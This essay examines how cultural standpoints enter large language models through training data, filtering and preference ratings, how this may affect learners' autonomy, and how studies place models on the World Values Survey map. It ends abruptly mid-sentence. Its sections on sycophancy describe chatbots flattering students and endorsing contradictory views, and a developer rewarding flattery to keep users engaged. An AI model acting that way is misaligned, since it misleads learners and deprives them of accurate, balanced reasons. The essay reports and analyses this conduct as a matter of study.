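# Cultural Bias and Manipulation in Large Language Models: Effects on What Learners Choose and Understand

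## Culture-bound knowledge, manipulation and learner autonomy

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. LLMs underlie AI tutors and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most students now use them. Their answers come from a particular cultural and linguistic standpoint, and whoever supplies their data, training or instructions can steer them. Researchers in education, computer science and philosophy disagree about whether this limits a learner's autonomy, roughly the ability to choose while aware of real alternatives and to understand the reasons for one's beliefs.

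A student might ask a chatbot why 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work in February 1919. The chatbot could give the correct dates and numbers and attribute the strike to low pay in the shipyards, but omit the fear of revolution that city officials and newspapers voiced at the time. Another accurate answer could put that fear first and the pay second. The student sees only one answer and cannot tell what it omits or why. Perhaps few documents mention the fear, a filter removed those documents, or the people who rated the model's answers during training preferred the explanation about pay.

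This case resembles a real study. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write accurate but differently framed summaries of the same strike, and readers' opinions shifted with the framing. Students can also come across such an answer without opening a chatbot. When Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, typed the strike's name into Google, an AI-written overview appeared above the links to Wikipedia and the University of Washington.

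### How a model acquires a standpoint

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a large collection of documents. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that actually comes at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The sum runs over the whole collection, so an account of an event carries weight roughly in proportion to how often it occurs there. Suppose that 100 otherwise similar documents contain the words "the strike began because", and that 90 continue with wages and 10 with politics. The model does best by giving wages a probability of about 0.9. If the chatbot then always picks the most likely continuation, every student will read about wages and none about politics.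 Most chatbots add some randomness, so the real effect is less extreme.

Post-training is the later training, on chosen examples and ratings, that shapes how the model answers users. The open model OLMo 3 is a useful example because its developers published the data for both pretraining and post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) list the datasets in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* The main pretraining set is 4.05 terabytes of mostly web text and accounts for 90% of the pretraining computation; a smaller, more heavily filtered set accounts for the rest. Post-training uses 3 gigabytes of example dialogues for the model to imitate and 810 megabytes of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization uses these pairs to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The two post-training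 sets together are about a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, but they strongly affect what users see.

Other developers vary this training process. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of example answers and preference training. Current reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, receiving rewards for answers that a program can check.

A model can pick up a standpoint before any developer makes a choice, because it can only learn from documents that exist. Many communities pass on what they know by speech, or write in languages with few web pages. Governments also add to the documents available. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a study of this influence. The researchers reasoned that a state's influence on the web should be strongest in its own language, so they asked commercial models the same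 political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other matters, the two languages did not differ beyond chance.

Developers then filter the existing documents to remove text that might make the model worse, often with mechanical rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training collection, gives examples of rules based on how often words repeat, how long the average word is and how many lines end in punctuation. A word-length limit that suits English will misjudge Chinese, where words have fewer characters, and German, where they have more. Other filters score a document by its resemblance to text that developers have already labelled good. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists one that relies on a model of Wikipedia's language and another trained to distinguish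 selected "high-quality" sources from ordinary web pages. These filters therefore define quality as whatever the reference texts have in common. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that such filters favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas and discard minority dialects.

The last choice is which answers to reward. Paid annotators rank a model's outputs, and their rankings become the "human preferences" that post-training aims at. The annotators bring their own backgrounds, but Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values take priority. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct those decisions, and *The Neutral Mask* states that it is unclear both whose values alignment training encodes and what those values are.

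### Culture-bound knowledge and its neighbours

Culture-bound knowledge is knowledge that a speaker or text presents as general, although its selection, framing or standards of relevance come from one culture or language community. For example, a chatbot might say without comment that the Second World War began in September 1939. That date is correct by the convention of European and American textbooks, but many Chinese accounts begin the war in July 1937, with Japan's full-scale invasion of China. A student who learns only the 1939 date also learns an unstated assumption that the earlier fighting in China was not part of the world war.

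Factual errors are a different problem because a reference book can settle them. If a chatbot says that the Seattle strike lasted a month, a learner can look up the dates and find that it ran from 6 to 11 February. A reference book cannot settle whether 1937 or 1939 counts as the start of the Second World War.

A model stereotypes when it treats people differently because of a group they appear to belong to. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies, cites work in which prompts with men's names drew more confident or more positive assessments than the same prompts with women's names. A tutor that marks this way does harm even if its syllabus is international.

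Political slant favours one side of a dispute within a society. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended by default to frame strikes, protests and similar events in American history in a liberal way. Culture-bound knowledge is a separate problem that can occur alongside such a slant. An account of a strike could balance American liberal and conservative views perfectly and still explain the strike in terms that make sense only in the United States. The categories overlap in practice but need different remedies, and a model that passes a test for political balance or factual accuracy may still fail one for cultural breadth.

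### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, including influence by good reasons. They call persuasion rational when it offers relevant facts and trustworthy evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. A chatbot persuades rationally when it gives the student wage figures for 1919, with a source to check.

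Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. A chatbot would manipulate a student learning about a strike by suggesting that only a naive reader could doubt its account. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which someone deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by inventing a quotation from a strike leader. Coercion changes the options themselves, as when a school platform refuses any essay that defends the employers. Nudging leaves every option open but changes how the options are arranged, for instance by always listing one essay topic first.

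The accurate but partial summary fits awkwardly into this scheme because it offers true reasons, which looks like rational persuasion, but withholds others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) allows that even purely informational nudges might manipulate through what they include and leave out. Akbulut and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it deliberately subverts reasoning, and the gaps in a summary of the Seattle strike may be unintentional. Philosophers dispute how much intent matters. A definition that doesn't require intent seems more useful for studying learners, since a student who cannot see an omission is no better off if it was accidental.

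The same study distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the disrespect for a person's reasoning involved in any attempt to manipulate them, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their detriment. Researchers can look for process harm in a model's text alone, but they need to study people to find outcome harm.

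### Two senses of manipulability

People can manipulate an LLM itself or use it to manipulate its users. They can steer the model through its data (as with state influence on the Chinese-language web), post-training, or instructions. Changing the instructions is the quickest way. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then, as Karell and colleagues recount, produced racist and antisemitic posts on the social media platform X.

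Steering a model does not guarantee that its users will be steered. Grok's posts were so blatant that many readers must have recoiled. A model can also influence its users when nobody intends it to, which is why Shu and colleagues distinguish latent from prompted bias. Latent bias is a slant that the prompt did not ask for, such as the liberal lean of GPT-4o's default history summaries. Prompted bias comes from instructions, as when a user tells the model to write like a conservative. Grok's case falls near the border between the two because the instructions came from the company, not from the people who read the posts. A student who receives a slanted summary usually cannot tell which kind of bias produced it.

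Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate, complicates both senses. A student who asks whether the strike was a revolutionary plot may be told yes, and so may a classmate who asks whether it was a simple pay dispute. Each student's existing view then seems to have an expert's endorsement, and the model's answers show no single slant that anyone could detect. Post-training will encourage sycophancy if annotators prefer answers that agree with them.

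### Learner autonomy and the chain of evidence

Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, in *Tools or crutches?*, treat learner autonomy as the question of whether learners can think and act independently. We can divide this into choosing and understanding. A learner chooses autonomously when they can see real alternatives. Someone who picks an essay topic from a chatbot's list of five chooses freely among the five, but may never learn that there were others. A learner understands autonomously when they hold a belief for reasons they can assess. For example, they can say why low pay explains a strike and what evidence would count against that explanation.

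Neither part requires working alone. Balzan and colleagues describe autonomy as partly strategic delegation, which means knowing when to rely on an outside system and when to go back to thinking for oneself. Everyone trusts experts about most things, so a student does not lose autonomy merely by asking a chatbot. Understanding is also different from remembering. Karell and colleagues found that people recalled more facts from AI-written history summaries than from human-written ones, even when the AI summaries had a political slant. A student could therefore do better on a factual quiz while understanding less about the alternatives.

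To show that LLMs limit autonomy by way of slanted answers, the evidence has to support four claims:

1. The answers slant consistently in some direction.
2. Learners rely on them.
3. Learners' beliefs or choices shift as a result.
4. Learners cannot notice or correct the shift.

An audit can establish the slant by sending a model many controlled questions and measuring patterns in its answers. Because it involves no learners, it cannot establish any of the later items on the list.

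Large surveys show that AI use is very common among students. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, which reports on the 2025 round of the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, found that on average across member countries, only 14% of students had never or almost never used AI for any of the schoolwork purposes it asked about. About one in five used it almost daily. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. These figures do not establish reliance, since a student may check every answer against a textbook. But 61% of the undergraduates had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts and 49% had used AI to summarise an article, and in both tasks the model selects what is relevant.

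Showing that a slanted answer changed people's beliefs requires a comparison, ideally an experiment that assigns some people to the slanted answer and others to a different source. Delikoura and colleagues diagram how a model's technical faults might affect educational outcomes through the way a learner interacts with the model and interprets its answers, a sequence that resembles the four claims above. However, they assembled the diagram from separate studies, which do not show that the same slant affected the same learners at every step.

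The fourth claim matters most, because the other three are often true of textbooks and teachers too. A textbook has a named author and publisher, and a library may hold a competing book. A chatbot may cite web pages, but a student cannot see which documents a filter removed from the training data or which draft answers annotators marked down. Even specialists struggle to get this information. Ceron and colleagues examined three model families and had access to post-training data only for OLMo 3.

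Students can still protect themselves to some extent. British undergraduates still name biased results among their main reasons for avoiding AI, although Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share who worry about this fell between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Schools can also teach students to check AI output. According to the OECD, about six in ten students said their lessons had included tasks on judging the quality of AI-generated information, but students from disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to have had such lessons.

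## Arguments about what a learner's autonomy requires

Slanted answers can change what students believe without making them any less autonomous. A good lecture changes beliefs too. Anyone who thinks that LLMs limit autonomy therefore has to explain what autonomy requires and how the models take it away. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A learner is autonomous only if they can see an adequate range of real options and have the means to assess the reasons for and against them.
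2. An LLM narrows or tilts the options and reasons that it presents.
3. The learner cannot readily detect this.
4. The learner relies on the LLM for those options and reasons.
5. Therefore, the LLM reduces the learner's autonomy.

The argument is incomplete because "reduces" implies a comparison, and none of the premises covers what the learner would have had without the LLM. Premise 1 also sets a threshold, and a narrower range can still be adequate. A student who sees fifteen of twenty explanations of a strike has hardly lost the ability to choose between them. The critic has to show either that the LLM makes the range inadequate or that the learner would otherwise have had a better one.

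### Options, reasons and other people

The idea of an adequate range comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there with enough food. He can decide when to eat, but he can't make any choice that would shape his life. Raz also imagines a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions are momentous, but they are all about survival. An adequate range therefore includes both large and small choices, and the options have to differ in ways that matter. By this standard, a chatbot that suggests five essay topics about shipyard wages offers a student less than one that suggests one topic about wages and another about the fear of revolution.

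Joel Feinberg had earlier raised a similar concern about children in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), arguing that children have some rights that they can use only as adults, such as the right to choose a career, and that other people can violate these rights in advance by closing off those options. One of the cases concerned Amish parents, whom the US Supreme Court had allowed to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Feinberg's version suits young learners because a ten-year-old cannot notice the absence of an approach to history that nobody has mentioned. But Claudia Mills later objected that no upbringing can keep every future open. Hours that a child spends on the violin are not available for gymnastics. An LLM is therefore at fault for leaving out options only if they matter to the learner and would have been easy to mention.

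Premise 1 also requires the means to assess reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, divide this into competency, the ability to think through a choice and act on it, and authenticity, which means that a person would, on reflection, endorse their values and goals as their own. People don't have to reflect every time, as long as they could in principle. A student who has only heard that the Second World War began in 1939 could still hold that belief autonomously if, after learning about the fighting in China from 1937, they would see good reasons to keep the later date. A student who would feel misled is in a worse position, although both give the same answer in a test.

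One objection is that autonomy is itself a culture-bound ideal. If a student asks a chatbot whether to study nursing, as her family wishes, and it treats those wishes as pressure to resist, it has already taken a side. Relational accounts of autonomy partly answer this objection. Susser and colleagues reject the idea that people choose alone, because people learn from their communities how to make independent decisions and get many of their options there. Balzan and colleagues start from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that defines autonomy as acting willingly and endorsing what one does. By that definition, the student can follow her family's wishes autonomously.

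Relational accounts of autonomy still expect people to endorse their own actions, and a tradition that puts obedience first may not accept even that. LLMs are still open to criticism under these accounts, because if a learner's autonomy depends on a community, a model that omits the community's knowledge may weaken both the learner's options and the relationships that provide them.

### Narrower than what?

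In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) argues that no AI system can be neutral. The argument relies on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that all understanding starts from assumptions that come from a person's history and culture. Lockwood concludes that developers should make a system's bias visible and open to challenge instead of trying to remove it. If this is right, premise 2 is true of every tutor, human or artificial, and a tilt is not harmful in itself. Any harm would depend on how large the tilt is and what the learner can do about it.

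A biased tutor may even widen a learner's options. If a village school's only history textbook gives one explanation of a war, a chatbot that offers five increases a pupil's autonomy compared with the textbook, even if all five are common in Western textbooks and it omits fifteen others. A broader tutor would increase it more. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept in *The calculator analogy* that LLMs can expand the ideas students consider, and cite an observation that students who brainstormed with one started with broader ideas but struggled to develop them in depth.

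I would count this as the best objection to the argument as it stands.

This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because the right comparison depends on the decision. A pupil without a teacher should compare the chatbot with having no teacher, while an education ministry choosing between tutors should compare the tutors. The effect on a whole class can also differ from the effect on each pupil. If thirty pupils each go from one explanation to the same five, each pupil has gained, but if their families had given them thirty different explanations, the class may now have less to disagree about.

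### What the learner can detect and contest

A student who asks a model whether historians disagree about when the Second World War began will probably learn that some date it to 1937. The bias in the model's default answer is easy to find, but only for a student who thinks to ask. If a community's account of an event never reached the training data, however, no question will bring it out. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for gaps in what a model has learned than for its choice of a default answer.

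How easily students can check a chatbot's work also depends on the subject. They can run a program it wrote to see whether it works, but they have no similar test for whether a historical summary has left out a cause. General warnings don't help much either. Susser and colleagues point out that people who want to resist manipulation need to know who is influencing them, how and why, and a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't give them this information.

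Philosophers who draw on Nietzsche worry less about whether people can detect a model's bias than about whether they can contest it. In their view, people have no fixed essence and form themselves by challenging the descriptions and ideals that others offer them. A daughter can argue with her father about what a good career is, and either of them may change their mind. An LLM gives her descriptions that reflect past texts, often without any sign of where they came from. She has almost no influence on the model in return, so other people's ideals shape her more than she shapes herself. If later models are trained on its output, old assumptions become even more common.

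Current chatbots weaken part of this argument, since a student can spend an hour disputing an account of the Seattle strike and get a reply to every point. But the conversation doesn't normally change the model right away, so the next student will start from the same default answer. A printed textbook doesn't change either when a student writes objections in the margin. Because one-way influence is so common, it doesn't show by itself that learners have lost autonomy.

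### Relying on the model

Frequent use of LLMs is not enough to support premise 4, because people also use calculators constantly. Voinea and colleagues compare the two tools by dividing a task into input, transformation and output. Friends who split a restaurant bill with a calculator still decide which numbers to enter, choose to divide them and interpret the result. The calculator handles only the transformation, while an LLM can also frame the question and explain what the answer means.

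Some teachers in the 1970s feared that calculators would make children forget how to count, but Voinea and colleagues report that later reviews found no general loss of skill. The largest gains came when teachers designed lessons around calculators. The comparison suggests that good teaching could also keep students thinking when they use LLMs, although teachers would have to protect more of the task because LLMs can do more of it.

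Balzan and colleagues offer a way to plan for this. They treat autonomy as a budget that students, teachers and machines share, and distinguish three kinds:

- Cognitive autonomy is control over one's own thinking.
- Epistemic autonomy is the ability to evaluate knowledge critically while depending on other people and tools.
- Political autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself and to question those in power.

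A student who uses an LLM to look up a date gives up little epistemic autonomy, although their memory may suffer. They give up more when they ask it to summarise an article, because they would normally have to judge what belongs in the summary and then whether it is any good. The LLM makes the first judgement, and a hurried student may skip the second. A beginner who asks an LLM to solve a programming exercise hands over the whole task. They can check the code by running it but learn almost nothing, so being able to detect errors does not guarantee understanding.

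The political part of the budget is easier to overlook. Balzan and colleagues describe a coding assistant that helps students find errors while building a company's preferences into how they work. The students may feel more capable while becoming less likely to question those preferences.

To draw up a budget, a school would list everyone and everything involved in a course, describe the autonomy each has, discuss what an AI tool would change, and then set a policy. This seems useful as a checklist, but it doesn't let schools calculate a balance, as a real budget would. Balzan and colleagues say that epistemic or political losses may outweigh cognitive gains, but they advise schools to describe autonomy instead of measuring it, which leaves no common unit for comparing the two. They also acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework.

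### Teachers and textbooks have a standpoint too

The choice of facts in a French teacher's history lessons or a Japanese textbook also reflects a cultural standpoint. If teaching from a cultural standpoint reduced autonomy in itself, almost nobody would ever have had an autonomous education. Critics of LLMs therefore need to identify what the models do to learners' autonomy that other teaching does not.

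A popular LLM and a textbook that a ministry requires in every school both reach millions of pupils. The LLM differs mainly in being used across countries and school subjects. The same model may explain a strike, mark an essay and recommend a career.

That makes dependence on a single source a more serious concern. Suppose that each of $n$ teachers independently leaves out some alternative with probability $q$. The chance that a student hears about it at least once is

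$$1-q^n$$

If ten teachers each have an 80% chance of leaving out an alternative, a student has about an 89% chance of hearing it from at least one of them. If the student instead asks one chatbot ten times, and it either always includes the alternative or always omits it, the chance stays at 20%. These numbers are only an illustration, since teachers who attended the same college are not independent and a chatbot's answers vary. But they show why many biased teachers can do less harm than one equally biased chatbot. Switching to another chatbot helps only if it omits different things.

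LLMs can also appear neutral. Pupils may know that their teacher grew up locally, belongs to a union or supports a political party, and can take that into account when judging what the teacher says. A chatbot has no personal background for them to consider. Encyclopedias have long seemed impartial too, though, so the difference is one of degree.

Accountability is harder to replace. A parent can complain to a head teacher about a lesson or a textbook, but Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, argue that technology companies now help decide what counts as knowledge in universities without the checks that academics face. They add that LLMs favour written knowledge over the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. A student could read everything a model offers on weaving and still not know how a good weaver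 judges the tension of a thread.

Lindebaum and colleagues fear that universities will drift into "organized immaturity", in which people lose their capacity to reason publicly under pressure from social and technical systems. "Immaturity" recalls Kant's term for the inability to think without someone else's guidance. Organized immaturity has three patterns. In infantilization, people leave their thinking to a supposed authority, as when students accept a polished summary without working through the problem. Reductionism treats people as sets of predictable behaviours. Totalization extends this influence into every part of life. Students who once helped to create knowledge become "epistemic consumers" and may carry the habit into work and politics.

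This is mostly a theory about where universities could be heading. Lindebaum and colleagues support it partly with a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but this correlation cannot show which caused the other. They also measure universities against the ideal of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the nineteenth-century reformer who wanted professors and students to pursue knowledge together, and admit that universities rarely achieved it. Students who copy slides in a lecture hall are also epistemic consumers. The theory is more convincing about accountability, because those students can at least find out who chose the slides.

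### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Defenders of LLMs can object that manipulation requires intention, and a gap in the training data has none. Whether this is true depends on how manipulation is defined. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses, in a way the person could not easily discover. This definition explains why manipulation feels like a trick, and why a clearly labelled fact sheet usually isn't manipulative. But it doesn't easily account for open tactics, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, where both the influence and its purpose are plain.

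Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulating someone as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice at hand. This definition fits the accurate but partial summary of the Seattle strike unusually well, because every sentence can be true while the reader attends to the wrong things. But manipulation still requires an attempt, and the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. On this account, an official who believes that pay was all that mattered does not manipulate students by telling a chatbot to discuss nothing else.

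Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Because they may still plan carefully, he prefers the term "indifference" to the earlier "carelessness" in *Rethinking Manipulation*. For example, someone who shares fake news to show loyalty to a group may not want to deceive anybody, but they don't choose the story for its truth.

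The three accounts give different verdicts on cases that could arise with an AI tutor:

| Case | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Noggle: making someone fall short of ideals | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the data that nobody intended | No, because nobody intends it | No, because nobody attempts it | Only if developers shaped the answers for another purpose, such as popularity |
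| A school secretly tells the tutor to omit evidence that it knows to be relevant | Yes, if this exploits a weakness such as students' trust | Yes | Yes |
| A school openly promotes a view that it sincerely holds | No, because the influence is open | No, by the school's own ideals | Depends on whether it chose the method to show students the reasons |
| A developer rewards flattery because it keeps students coming back | Yes, if students cannot easily notice | Yes, if the developer thinks the praise undeserved | Yes |

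Klenk's account suits LLMs best because applying it means asking whether post-training rewards answers for laying out good reasons or for sounding pleasant, which researchers can investigate. Real ratings probably reflect both. But the account may be too broad. Few of us would call it manipulation to dress up for a job interview, even though people do not choose their clothes to reveal reasons for hiring them.

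The encyclopedia lists several other ways to describe technology that influences people but lacks human-like intentions. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or hold designers responsible for taking too little care. These choices matter more for deciding whom to blame than for the argument about autonomy, because none of its premises is about manipulation.

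### From manipulation to lost autonomy

Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, that the opposite inference, from manipulation to lost autonomy, also fails. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps its users escape social expectations by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their motives. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends whose company seemed merely conventional and starts training for a triathlon. She understands and endorses her reasons, so she appears to be autonomous, but the app has such power over her life that she also appears to be manipulated.

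The example is not decisive, because Breakthrough is quite open about what it does, and Susser and colleagues could therefore deny that it manipulates Cordula. But Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how they came to endorse it, and then how they came to accept the grounds for that. Manipulation could occur at any step. If a definition of autonomy ruled it out at every step, hardly anyone would count as autonomous.

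Sarah Buss, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, goes further and argues that manipulation does not undermine autonomy by taking away choice, since manipulators usually depend on their targets to choose. One could reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen goals. Manipulation might even increase autonomy overall, as when a teacher tricks a student into taking a course that later opens up new careers. Susser and colleagues would still see harm in this, because the teacher interfered with how the student decides, whatever the result.

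Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers must show empirically that a technology reduces autonomy. For learners, this means finding out whether they can still see alternatives and give reasons for their choices.

### Missing concepts and missing practice

Learners can also lack the concepts they need to understand their own lives. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice when it results from unfair gaps in a society's shared ideas. Lockwood repeats Fricker's best-known example, in which women who faced sexual harassment at work in the 1960s had no accepted term for it and struggled to make others understand.

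A school example might be a 14-year-old who interprets for her parents at the clinic and the bank several times a week and falls behind with homework. Because nobody at the school has a concept for this work, she and her teachers blame poor organisation. A chatbot would reinforce the mistake if it offered time management tips. But it could also tell her that researchers study "child language brokering", which would give her a term the school lacked. A chatbot can help most in this way when someone has already written about the concept.

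Nikolaidis's concept of formative epistemic injustice concerns harm to a person's development as a knower. A school might give pupils in its lower track an AI tutor that explains everything and tests their recall, while pupils in the upper track debate conflicting sources. After five years, both groups might know the same dates, but only the upper track would have had much practice weighing evidence. Even a perfectly balanced tutor could cause this harm by weighing the evidence for pupils, so repairing premise 2 would leave part of the problem unsolved.

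Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to make such harms measurable. They define a deficit as the distance between an ideal condition $I^*$ and the actual condition $I$:

$$\Delta_I = |I^* - I|$$

For formative injustice, $I^*$ is the educational resources a society has and $I$ is those a particular pupil can reach. If the upper track practises ten reasoning skills and the lower track six, the lower track's deficit is four. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice when it is systematic and follows prejudice about people's identities, so one pupil's bad luck would not qualify.

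The formula works less well for hermeneutical injustice, which it measures as the gap between a society's shared concepts and those an individual can use. In Fricker's example, the society itself lacked the concept. Everyone had equal access to the same defective stock of ideas, so on a literal reading the deficit would be zero. An auditor who compared a chatbot's answers only with existing textbooks would likewise miss any concept the textbooks lacked.

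### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Schools have to teach some things before pupils can judge them, so indoctrination cannot simply mean teaching without debate. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* compares definitions based on the content, method or outcome of teaching.

If indoctrination means teaching an ideology, a chatbot that promotes liberal democracy would indoctrinate, but so would ordinary civics lessons. If it means getting people to believe things without letting them evaluate the reasons, chatbots mostly don't seem to indoctrinate, since students can question them without fear of punishment. Ranalli notes that this definition has a problem, because skilled indoctrinators often supply arguments and prepared replies to critics. A chatbot can produce any number of these, and a student who has learned many rebuttals may still never have considered that the critics could be right.

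The outcome-based definition handles this case better. Under it, teaching indoctrinates when it produces dogmatism, a tendency to ignore or dismiss relevant challenges to one's beliefs. Relevance matters because a pupil loses nothing of value by refusing to debate whether the Earth is flat, but does lose something by dismissing the 1937 date without listening, since informed historians defend that date.

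On this definition, a chatbot can indoctrinate without anyone intending it. A sycophantic model could do this by repeatedly assuring a student that people who disagree with them have nothing to teach them. Reimers and Guo (2026) discussed the question with Google's Gemini in *Illumination or Indoctrination?* and could not agree with each other on whether using LLMs for research necessarily leads to indoctrination. Under the outcome-based definition, a researcher could check individual cases by giving students a good objection to something they had learned from a chatbot and seeing whether they considered it.

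## Tests of whose values and culture the models express

Researchers can test whose outlook a model's answers reflect by giving it a questionnaire that people around the world have already answered. Many use the World Values Survey, an international project that has surveyed representative samples of people on religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Others score the advice a model gives, or ask it about customs without naming a country and record which country it picks. The results differ on how Western the models are, partly because a model can express one culture's values while taking its examples from another.

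### From ten answers to a point on a map

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and different sexual orientations.

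Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The final version of the study came out in September 2024. Its method has five steps:

1. Build the map from people's answers. Tao and colleagues took 393,536 survey responses from 2005 to 2022 and extracted ten questions, on matters such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that vary most between people, then reduced the ten answers to two scores.
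2. Put the same questions to the model. Each prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and asked for a number only. Nine other versions used phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen".
3. Standardise each answer by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation, then combine the answers with the same weights as in step 1.
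4. Rescale the two scores, $\mathrm{PC}_1$ and $\mathrm{PC}_2$, to the units of the published map:

$$x = 1.81\,\mathrm{PC}_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,\mathrm{PC}_2 - 0.01$$

5. Average the positions from the ten prompts and measure the straight-line distance to each country.

A higher $x$ means more self-expression and a higher $y$ means more secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, later repeated the procedure with twelve models, ten of which answered enough questions to get a position. The average of those ten was (2.97, 0.59), and the reference position that they took from the earlier study was (3.35, 0.50). The distance between the two is

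$$d = \sqrt{(2.97-3.35)^2 + (0.59-0.50)^2} = \sqrt{0.1444+0.0081} \approx 0.39$$

The distance to a country is calculated the same way, with the country's coordinates in place of the second point. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so a distance of 0.39 is small.

The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so people in countries that are close together on both axes can still disagree about a lot.

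### What the GPT models' positions showed

All five models leaned towards self-expression. Their values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from those of African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o was furthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. The models varied more on the religious axis, with no clear trend from older to newer ones.

Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country would. They changed the opening line to describe a person born and living in Thailand, for example, and repeated this for every country. For GPT-4o, the average distance between the model's answers and the country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied enormously:

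| Country | Distance without cultural prompting | Distance with cultural prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

The prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of people in 71% of countries and territories. For Finland, however, the model's default answers were much closer to Finnish ones than the answers it gave when told to respond as a Finn. Newer models can have similar trouble. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which uses different cultural dimensions and a different distance scale, reports that when GPT-5 was told to answer as a French person, its answers were 159 points from France but only 75 from the United States.

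A model's idea of a country can therefore differ a good deal from the country, and models' default answers seem to resemble a stereotype of Americans more than Americans themselves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had four models rate 150 everyday scenarios, first for named societies and then with no society named, which gave their default ratings. In three of the four, the default ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and in the fourth they were second closest. But when the paper compared the defaults with people's survey answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 societies.

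### How far to trust the coordinates

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed on the self-expression side of the map, including four from China, so the lean doesn't require an American developer. But landing on that side is a weaker result than landing beside Finland, because it also includes non-Western countries such as Uruguay.

The exact positions are much less dependable. GPT-4o scored (3.66, 0.18) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored (6.05, −1.72). The distance between them is 3.05, more than the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study. The positions are less dependable partly because a country's position averages the answers of many survey respondents who disagree, while a model may give the same extreme answer every time. For example, several models always chose 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable.

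To see how much of a model's position was noise, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the questions with different random seeds and reworded the opening instructions in 30 ways. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

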